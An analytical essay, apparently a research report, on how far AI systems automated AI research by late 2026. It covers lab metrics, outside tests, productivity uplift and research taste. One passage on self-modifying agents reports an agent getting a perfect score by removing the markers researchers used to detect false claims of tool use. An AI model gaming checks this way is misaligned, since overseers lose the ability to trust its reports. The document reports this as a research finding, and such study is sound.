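The lag can shrink without the frontier moving faster. Suppose the best model improves by 15 ECI points a year and the best open model starts twelve months behind. If the lag shrinks to four months over two years, the best open model has gained 40 points, while the best model has kept its pace and gained 30. The lag in months would also shrink if the frontier sped up and the gap in points stayed the same, even though the followers would be no closer in capability.

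Followers can still help advance the frontier by inventing something that the leaders adopt, or by forcing the leaders to spend more on research to stay ahead. Distillation alone contributes less, since it mainly reproduces abilities that another model already has. The test of whether diffusion accelerates progress is how quickly the best models improve.

### Whether diffusion always speeds up progress

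Secrecy makes laboratories repeat each other's work. If ten equal laboratories make the same discoveries in secret, the knowledge of each grows only as fast as its own staff can manage. If they shared everything and divided up the work, each would benefit from ten times as much research, and with λ at 0.5 all of them would progress about 3.2 times as fast. If openness also discouraged investment, the total amount of research would have to fall by nine tenths to cancel this gain. In practice, secrets leak and laboratories' work overlaps only partly, so a smaller loss of investment could cancel the benefit.

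Sharing reduces the inventor's reward. Suppose a new training method costs $3 billion to develop and earns its inventor an extra $1 billion a month until rivals copy it. With a four-month lead, the company makes $1 billion in profit. With a two-month lead, it loses $1 billion and would do better to wait for somebody else to develop the method. Faster diffusion would then delay the invention.

Studies of other industries provide evidence for both effects. The economist Heidi Williams found in 2013 that genes that the company Celera sequenced first and restricted access to attracted 20% to 30% less follow-on research and product development than freely available genes. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei found in 2023 that patenting fell by 16% to 19% when American states made non-competes easier to enforce. By contrast, Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Williams found in 2015 that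 companies neglect cancer drugs that take a long time to test, partly because less of the patent term remains when the drugs reach the market.

The non-compete study is the most relevant to AI laboratories because it measures the net effect of looser non-compete rules. Looser rules let employees take ideas to rivals, which should weaken the incentive to invest, yet patenting was higher. This result may not carry over to AI laboratories, because training a leading AI model costs far more than an ordinary company's research, and the incentive to invest matters more when an invention is expensive and easy to copy.

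Leading laboratories have so far earned a great deal even though their leads are short. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, when open models were only a few months behind. Diffusion is therefore unlikely to have removed the incentive to invest so far, though it could do so if the lag shrinks much further.

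Secrecy may also weaken the talent loop. Students learn from published methods and build reputations by publishing their own, so the field becomes harder to enter when laboratories hide their best work. Each laboratory benefits from researchers who learned from what others published, and it can keep its own methods secret without reducing the supply of such researchers much. If all laboratories do this, newcomers will have less to learn from.

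### What changes when a company can copy skills

A human researcher who learns to diagnose failing training runs can teach a few colleagues over several months. If an AI system learns the same skill and its developer stores it in the model's weights, every copy the developer runs has the skill as soon as the new version is installed. Passing the skill on is then quick and cheap, even if developing it is still slow and expensive.

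Using AI workers removes most of the limits on ψ, because a company needs only chips to run them and systems good enough for the work, not visas or five-year doctorates. The same condition then applies, but the response could be much larger. Anthropic's filing offers an early sign of how quickly such labour can grow. By Rai's account, the value of the company's internal use of Claude, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. That figure covers sales and operations as well as research, and it measures how much staff used Claude, not how much they discovered with it.

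However, the copying happens inside one company. Other laboratories get the skill only if the owner releases the weights, someone steals them, or rivals reproduce the skill through distillation or their own research. As more of a laboratory's know-how ends up in its models, hiring away its researchers will transfer less of that know-how.

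## What it means for AI to automate AI research, and how much it does now

A company can copy its AI systems cheaply, but the copies speed up research only if they can do the work. By late 2026, AI systems at the leading laboratories wrote most of the code and ran many of the experiments, while people still chose nearly all research directions. The companies' headline figures range from 26% to over 90%, mainly because they measure different things.

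### The steps of AI research

Suppose a team wants a language model to make fewer mistakes with long documents. It first chooses a question, such as whether the mistakes come from the training data or from the design of the network. It then designs an experiment to distinguish the two, perhaps by training four small models that differ in only one respect. Somebody writes the code, starts the runs and fixes them when they crash. The team judges whether any difference between the models is real or due to chance. The company then decides whether to use the change in its next large model, where a mistake would be very expensive.

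*When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how Anthropic divides these steps between people and AI systems. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) does the same for OpenAI, and its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates how often OpenAI's coding agents complete different kinds of research task on their own. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs code for long stretches without instructions at each step.) TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives more of the November figures. The table combines these accounts with one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

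| Step | What AI systems did by late 2026 | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Proposed and tested their own ideas in some projects | Set the research priorities |
| Designing an experiment | Designed every experiment in one Anthropic safety project | Chose that project's problem and wrote its scoring rules |
| Writing code | Wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase | Set the goals and reviewed much of the code |
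| Running and debugging | Succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs at OpenAI, and at 35% of tasks launching them | Took over or corrected the agents when they failed |
| Judging results | Succeeded at 58% of analysis tasks at OpenAI | Decided which results to trust and pursue |
| Deciding what to train next | Very little; high-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote | Decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model |

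Success varies widely even within one step. OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models, though coding is supposedly their strongest skill. Monitoring a run may be easier because the warning signs are usually known in advance.

The time savings are easiest to see in debugging. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

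The safety project in the table shows that AI systems can also design experiments when someone else has defined success. Anthropic's agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weaker model's performance and the performance of the stronger model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. But the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the two people, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

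New ideas still came mainly from people. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the central ideas behind two recent models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), the researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited only people. These are only a few accounts, and people may well remember their own contributions better than Codex's.

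### From assistance to full automation

Automation can be divided into four degrees. With *assistance*, a person does the task and an AI system supplies pieces of it, such as a few lines of code. With *delegation*, a person specifies a whole task, the AI system does it, and the person checks the result. In *AI-led work*, a person sets a broad goal and the system works out the method, with people supervising. In *full automation*, AI systems also choose the questions, judge the answers and train their successors, without needing anyone to step in.

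Anthropic describes its own history in similar terms. Its staff wrote all their own code until 2023, then copied snippets from chatbots until 2025, when they began to use agents that could edit whole files. By mid-2026 its agents could run code for hours and hand parts of the work to other agents. However, a laboratory can be at different levels for different steps.

In the example of the team with the long documents, the lead researcher suspects that the model loses track of word order, so she tells an agent to compare three ways of encoding it in a small model. The agent writes 5,000 lines of code, runs thirty trials and draws a chart. She reads the chart, drops two of the methods and asks for a larger test of the third. The agent wrote all the code but directed none of the research. If it had instead chosen the question and told her what to type, it would have directed the research without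 writing any of the code.

The level of automation can also be described by who checks the result. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on AI systems that improve themselves or their own work. It distinguishes loops in which a person reviews each change, loops in which an automatic test scores the changes and people audit the outcome, and closed loops with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe the second kind. A company could therefore remove people from almost all the work and still depend on them to notice when the automatic test was rewarding the wrong thing.

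People disagree about how much the remaining human part matters. Anthropic argues that advances like the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark makes the same case in *Automating AI Research*. He concludes that AI can already automate much, and perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that it's unclear how much of the research it can automate. As some evidence against his view, he notes that the Go program AlphaGo played a famously original move, known as move 37, in 2016, and that ten years later no AI system had produced a more impressive insight to replace it as the standard example.

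### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into the production codebase that Anthropic's records attribute to Claude. It is too low in one respect, because the records have gaps and some of the lines not attributed to Claude came from automatic tools rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

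More importantly, lines of code are a poor measure of research. A thousand lines of routine tests count a thousand times as much as a one-line change that makes a model train properly. The figure also doesn't show who decided what to build, and it includes code for Anthropic's products as well as for its models.

A newer index comes closer to measuring research. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic found that Claude was "leading" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Inc. Russia, reporting on a letter that the AI Security Institute's leaders sent to the British prime minister on 30 November, wrote that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI played a substantial part in more than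 90% of the research work. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

The 26% figure measures work that Claude leads, and the 90% figure measures work it takes part in. Both are much less informative about whether Claude chooses the work, since a person could have assigned every task that Claude "leads" in Anthropic's sense.

The index has other weaknesses. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model that overestimates what Claude contributed would inflate the share. The result also depends on how the company divides its work into tasks. Choosing which large model to train may take a few meetings and affect all the work that follows, but it could count for no more than a week of data cleaning.

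Claude's share can also rise without Claude replacing anybody. Suppose people lead 100 tasks, and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share becomes 35 out of 135, or 26%, although people still lead everything they led before. Anthropic says some of Claude's work is like this, including a batch of more than 800 fixes that the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

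The most direct evidence about judgement comes from a test in which Claude models chose the next step in a research session. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour, and showed the models only the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the researcher's next step or the model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time in April 2026.

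Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so this result does not show that Claude has better research judgement than people. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, researchers would have to be taking detours at over two thirds of such moments for the model to win most comparisons. The judge may also favour suggestions that resemble its own, and nobody carried out the suggestions to see whether they worked. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because the moments and the method stayed the same, but the improvement it shows is in avoiding known detours.

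Claude does far better when the goal is fixed. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The gain was so large partly because the original program was inefficient, so gains in real training would probably be much smaller. Still, the comparison with people suggests that Claude is already superhuman at some well-defined kinds of optimisation.

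### What OpenAI and Google have reported

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The company uses the term for a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The claim is hard to check because OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a success rate that a system must reach to qualify. The company has published success rates only for shorter tasks. Between March and October, according to OpenAI, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are for agents working alone, whereas an "intern" may have help. People often helped agents in the six months before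 the September report, intervening at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded.

The success rates are also uncertain. An AI classifier estimates them from records of real work, and the September analysis left out cases whose outcome was uncertain. If those cases failed more often than the rest, the true rates were lower. The rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents. As researchers learn what agents are good at, they may delegate more of those tasks, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. But if they give better agents harder work, the rate will understate the improvement. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in delegation could explain part of the rise.

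OpenAI also measures how long the agents work. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. By October, Infobae reports, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The two figures can't be compared directly, because the first is per day of human labour and the second is per researcher per calendar day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warns that the first shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. That figure also includes time agents spend on dead ends.

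Spending on agents has also grown quickly. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. According to Inc. Russia's account of the AI Security Institute's letter, agent use in September, valued at list prices, was worth about twice what OpenAI paid its researchers, excluding shares. These figures measure how heavily researchers rely on agents, and OpenAI's actual costs are probably lower.

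OpenAI also tracks results with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its models have improved by 16.4 points a year on that index since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since late 2024. Such an index can show that progress has sped up, but it can't separate the contribution of AI agents from that of chips or staff.

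Google has published less than Anthropic about its use of AI in research. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported in 2026 that AI generated half of the new code at Google, up from more than a quarter in October 2024. The figure covers the whole company, including products such as Search and Maps, so it is an even weaker measure of AI's role in research than Anthropic's code share. Google's AI researchers may not use AI any less than Anthropic's, even though Google's figure is lower.

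Sarma and colleagues note that no laboratory systematically reports how much of its research it has automated, how much compute it uses for AI-directed experiments, or how many improvements came from AI systems' ideas. The last figure would be the most informative, and the closest published substitute is OpenAI's interviews about the origins of its recent models.

### What outside tests found

Tests by people outside the companies give a less favourable picture of how well AI does open-ended research. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues from several universities and the AI Security Institute published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but were not yet public, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.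 The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for the conference.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, additional credit for chips, and access to the web. The agents read the literature, set up the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers without help. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers found the experiments poorly designed, the conclusions unsupported and the writing almost impossible to follow.

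The agents failed despite receiving plenty of criticism. Another agent and several automated tools reviewed their drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. In dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. Yet the agents kept pursuing unpromising directions, gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, and stopped before spending half of their $3,000 budget. A graduate student with the same reviews and money left over would probably have started again with a better experiment.

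Two papers are too few to support a general success rate. The original authors had also spent months on the same questions and may have favored their own approach, though that could hardly explain scores as low as 1 and 2. A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results on one of the questions. Newer models may do better, and a laboratory's agents normally work with researchers who can tell them when to give up.

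A test by METR avoids the problem of grading papers by using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

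METR estimates that people in the contest needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, so $10,000 of human work would buy about 4% at that rate. An AI system's "expenditure horizon" is METR's term for the budget at which the system and a person achieve equal gains. On smaller budgets, the AI system achieves more. METR's estimates of this horizon for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, but the figure for human work is very uncertain. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI systems' ideas were usable in principle, though many weren't very original.

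PostTrainBench measures how well an AI agent can improve a small open model that has had only its first stage of training. The benchmark compares the agent's result on a given test with that of versions trained by professional researchers at the models' developers. According to Clark, the best AI systems scored 25% to 28% in April 2026, against 51% for the human-trained versions. Whole teams produced those versions, so they are a demanding standard for a single agent.

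These results are compatible with the laboratories' figures, because at OpenAI and Anthropic people select the tasks, supply the context and correct many of the mistakes. The outside tests remove that help, and the agents then do worst at deciding what is worth doing. METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic had much better access than any of these tests, but it mainly examined the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic removed most of the investigation's reasoning about AI's contribution from the public version.

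### Does an improved system make better improvements?

None of these tests shows whether improvements build on one another. Testing that takes an experiment with several rounds, in which the product of each round carries out the next. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues ran one in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They started with a simple coding agent, a language model with a program that let it read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, an agent from a growing archive studied a record of its failures and rewrote its own program. The experimenters' software then tested the new version on real software bugs and added it to the archive if it still worked.

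After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the bugs, up from 20% for the first. The language model stayed the same, so all the improvement came from the program around it. Later agents had better tools for editing files, for example, and could generate several solutions and choose among them. Many of the changes also helped when the researchers substituted a different language model, which suggests that the improvements the agents found were not specific to one model.

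The researchers also tested whether better agents made better improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the modifications, so skill at modifying never changed. Its agents improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off, and the agents ended well below those from the full system. The improved agents therefore seem to have been better at making further improvements. The set-up favoured this result, because modifying an agent was a coding task and the test rewarded coding skill.

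In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that in similar families of self-modifying agents, an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants became. Some weaker agents had much more successful descendants than some high-scoring ones. A laboratory that always built on its best-scoring system could therefore miss the one most capable of further improvement.

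These experiments also depended on a fixed test that people had chosen. One of Zhang and colleagues' runs aimed to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used their tools, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. Chen and colleagues regard the reliability of the test as the main limit on every kind of self-improvement they surveyed. AI systems improve themselves well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and much less reliably where it can't. Whether a research direction is promising is among the hardest things to check, because finding out may take months.

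Similar methods have already sped up the training of a leading model, though only slightly. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models propose programs and automatic tests select the best. It found a way to make one component of Gemini's own training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The speedup frees some compute for other work, but it doesn't make Gemini better at finding further speedups.

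## From faster tasks to faster research

AlphaEvolve sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the component had taken up about 5% of the total. Much the same happens when AI systems speed up part of a researcher's work. People use "speed-up" for the time saved on a task, the rise in a researcher's total output, and the rise in the pace of AI progress. Each is usually smaller than the one before.

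### From one task to a day's work

Suppose a researcher spends half her day coding and the other half in meetings, reading and planning, and an AI system makes her coding four times as fast. Eight hours of work now takes her five, so she works 1.6 times as fast overall. If all her colleagues gain as much, and progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to labour, AI progress becomes only about 1.26 times as fast, because the laboratory still has the same chips for experiments.

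Uplift is how many times more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. It is hard to measure because people change what they do when some tasks take less time. In a May note, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends half of each eight-hour day on documents and half on software changes. A document takes her an hour with or without AI. A software change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. She used to finish four documents and 0.8 changes a day, and now she finishes four of each.

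Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 1.67. Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. If the value of her work is the square root of the product of documents and changes, as METR assumes, it has risen by a factor of 2.24. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) derive a general rule that the gain in value lies between the two speed-ups if people divide their time to maximize value.

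People who say that AI made their work three times as fast are usually thinking of the tasks they do now that they have AI, so their answer overstates the gain in value. Some of these are what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have shown well enough.

These tasks can account for much of the apparent gain. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of work that seven of its technical staff did with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same tasks without AI. The implied time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 13, but METR treats them as a soft upper bound on uplift. In a check of eight software changes that one employee made, about 47% of the estimated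 time was for work the employee wouldn't have done without AI.

### When part of the work stays slow

If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1−s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. If AI does 80% of a 100-hour project three times as fast, that part takes 26.7 hours and the rest still takes 20. The total is 46.7 hours, so the project goes about 2.1 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

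| Share of the work AI does | AI is 3 times as fast | AI is 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.9 | 9.2 | 100 |

Extending AI from 80% to 99% of the work speeds it up only modestly if AI is three times as fast as people, but if AI does its share in almost no time, the last few percentage points add more speed than all the earlier ones combined.

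The share s is based on the time that the work took before AI. In another METR example, a researcher spends four hours a day coding with Claude at four times the old speed and four hours in meetings. The coding would once have taken 16 hours, so s is 80%, even though coding takes up only 50% of the day now, and the speed-up is 2.5. But this speed-up again applies to the new list of tasks, some of which may not be worth much.

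The formula underestimates the speedup if people whose work AI has taken over can help with the rest. Suppose a project needs 80 days of coding, then 20 days in which two scientists analyse the results. If the coding became instant, the project would be five times as fast. If two engineers freed from coding could share the analysis, it might take ten days, and the project would be ten times as fast.

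It is also too pessimistic if researchers can reorganise their work to need less of the slow part. A researcher who used to spend a week deciding which of five methods to try can now ask an AI system to implement and compare all five, though this uses more chips than testing one.

Somebody has to check what the AI system produces. If AI does 80% of the work in no time but checking the output takes 10% of the original time, the work gets done 3.3 times faster instead of 5. If checking takes more time than AI saves, the work takes longer than it would without AI.

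### Trials and surveys

AI apparently slowed down some very experienced programmers in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. They then randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each of 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

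Screen recordings help explain the result. The developers wrote less code themselves when they could use AI, but they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The projects were also unusually hard for an AI system to improve, because they averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards that experienced contributors knew by heart.

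The trial provides little evidence about the AI systems of late 2026, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The more important finding now is that people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had sped them up at all, which is good reason to doubt self-reported gains.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools in a trial that began in August 2025, collecting data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. The ten who had taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI and the 47 newcomers needed 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero.

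These estimates are probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less attractive. METR thinks AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but it can't tell from this trial by how much.

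Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's ability to judge their own productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. We would expect this gap if people were doing more Cadillac tasks.

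Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR was able to look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

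Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a poll of about 130 people for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the technical report published with the model in April 2026), the median estimate was that AI had made them about four times as productive. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys compare the time their current tasks take with the time those tasks would have taken without AI, which would inflate the result. But Anthropic's researchers have better models and more practice with them than most of METR's respondents, so their true productivity gain may well be higher too.

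### More code, and what comes of it

Company records measure what people produced without relying on their own estimates. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds it to the company's code. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

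By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI, but output per developer had only doubled. The share of code written by AI, such as Anthropic's 80%, is therefore a poor measure of uplift by itself.

AI probably didn't cause all of the increase either. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same months to account for changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Two other methods gave gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with practice. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

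Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects. AI research involves both new and older code, since laboratories write new programs for many experiments but run them on training systems built up over years.

Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the company coped mainly by having people check less. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. Reversals of earlier changes did not become more common, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality but doesn't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. Less checking may be riskier in research, where a mistake in an experiment can produce a plausible but wrong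 result that nobody has a reason to reverse.

More code doesn't necessarily lead to much more finished software. According to *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

### From researchers' output to the pace of progress

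Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used this figure to estimate how much more research they were doing. He assumed that they had spent about half their time coding before AI, and that AI helped only with coding.

If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, as the sequence formula assumes, those researchers could at most have doubled their research and would have needed at most twice as much code. Since they merged eight times as much, either extra code can partly substitute for other work, or a lot of it contributes little. Kwa's model relies mainly on the first explanation. If research output has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to code, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This result hardly changes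 if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work.

The estimate changes more if the new code is worth less than the old. In the early-2025 trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for the extra lines and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His best guess is about 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If research responded to extra code as weakly as software releases seem to, an eightfold increase in code would multiply research output by only about 1.7.

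The pace of AI progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the slow-corporations thought experiment, in which the elasticity of progress is 0.55 with respect to labour and 0.45 with respect to compute. Under this rule, if compute stays the same, an uplift of 2.8 makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

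Anthropic's own assessment is compatible with this. In April 2026 the Mythos Preview system card put the acceleration "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the overall pace of progress, and in September Anthropic again found no such doubling. A doubling that came only from buying more chips would not be AI-attributable. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models, as Marketplace reported it, implies that AI alone made progress on certain tasks roughly 1.8 times as fast, which is also a little short of a doubling.

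The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is harder to reconcile with the company's finding. By Greenblatt's rule, that gain would make progress 2.1 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated their gains or labour matters less than the rule assumes. Given the record of self-reported gains, I think overestimation is more likely, but it is hard to be sure because Anthropic has not published the method behind its finding.

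### Does AI have research taste?

The April system card also stated that AI had mostly accelerated engineering, not research judgement. Much of that judgement is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Research taste is the main candidate for a lasting bottleneck because research directions are hard to check. Even afterwards, a laboratory rarely finds out what would have happened had it chosen another.

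Attempts to have AI systems do research alone, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, have often failed partly because the systems lacked taste. In January 2026 Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra described four attempts to have AI agents write machine-learning papers. Three of the attempts failed. Trehan and Chopra blamed weak judgement about experiments, but also mistakes in execution that better taste alone would not have fixed, such as abandoning the planned method for a simpler one when the code became difficult.

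Research ideas from AI systems look better before anyone has tried them. In a blind comparison run by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, experts rated an AI system's ideas as more novel than people's. In a follow-up study, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out one of the ideas. Ratings then fell much further for the AI system's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The AI system dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but the study shows why high ratings for untested ideas are weak evidence of research taste.

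There is also evidence that AI systems are acquiring research taste. Chan and colleagues note that in some situations they already predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2025) asked models and human experts which of two competing ideas had performed better in experiments. On questions about language processing, a model trained for the task was right 64% of the time and the experts 49%. Models without this training did no better than chance.

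The experts did no better than chance either. Perhaps even good researchers can't predict much from a short description, and their taste shows in how they react to early results. Anthropic's test of next steps comes closer to measuring that skill, and Claude got better at it within months, though only at avoiding known detours. AI systems therefore seem to be improving at small choices whose results are soon known. There is much less evidence about choices that take a year to prove right or wrong, and those may matter most.

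### If taste stays scarce

Suppose choosing directions and interpreting results take up 10% of researchers' time, and AI does the other 90% ten times as fast. Research is then 5.3 times as fast as without AI. Doubling the speed of the AI systems raises this to 6.9, and doubling it again raises it to 8.2. The speed-up stays below ten however fast they become. Each improvement in coding would speed up the next round of research by less than the last one did, so the feedback loop would weaken.

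Laboratories could respond by training more people to make these decisions, or by trying more ideas and choosing less carefully. If one in five of a good researcher's experiments leads to an improvement, but only one in twenty of an AI system's, the AI system needs four times as many experiments for each improvement. Running the extra experiments could work well when they are small and cost a few dollars each. It would be very expensive for experiments near the size of a leading model, and compute would replace taste as the bottleneck.

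Scarce research taste could also become worth more as other labour becomes cheaper, because a researcher who directs a thousand AI agents towards a better question makes all the agents' work more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that if compute for running AI researchers grows much faster than the human workforce, each additional unit of compute adds less.

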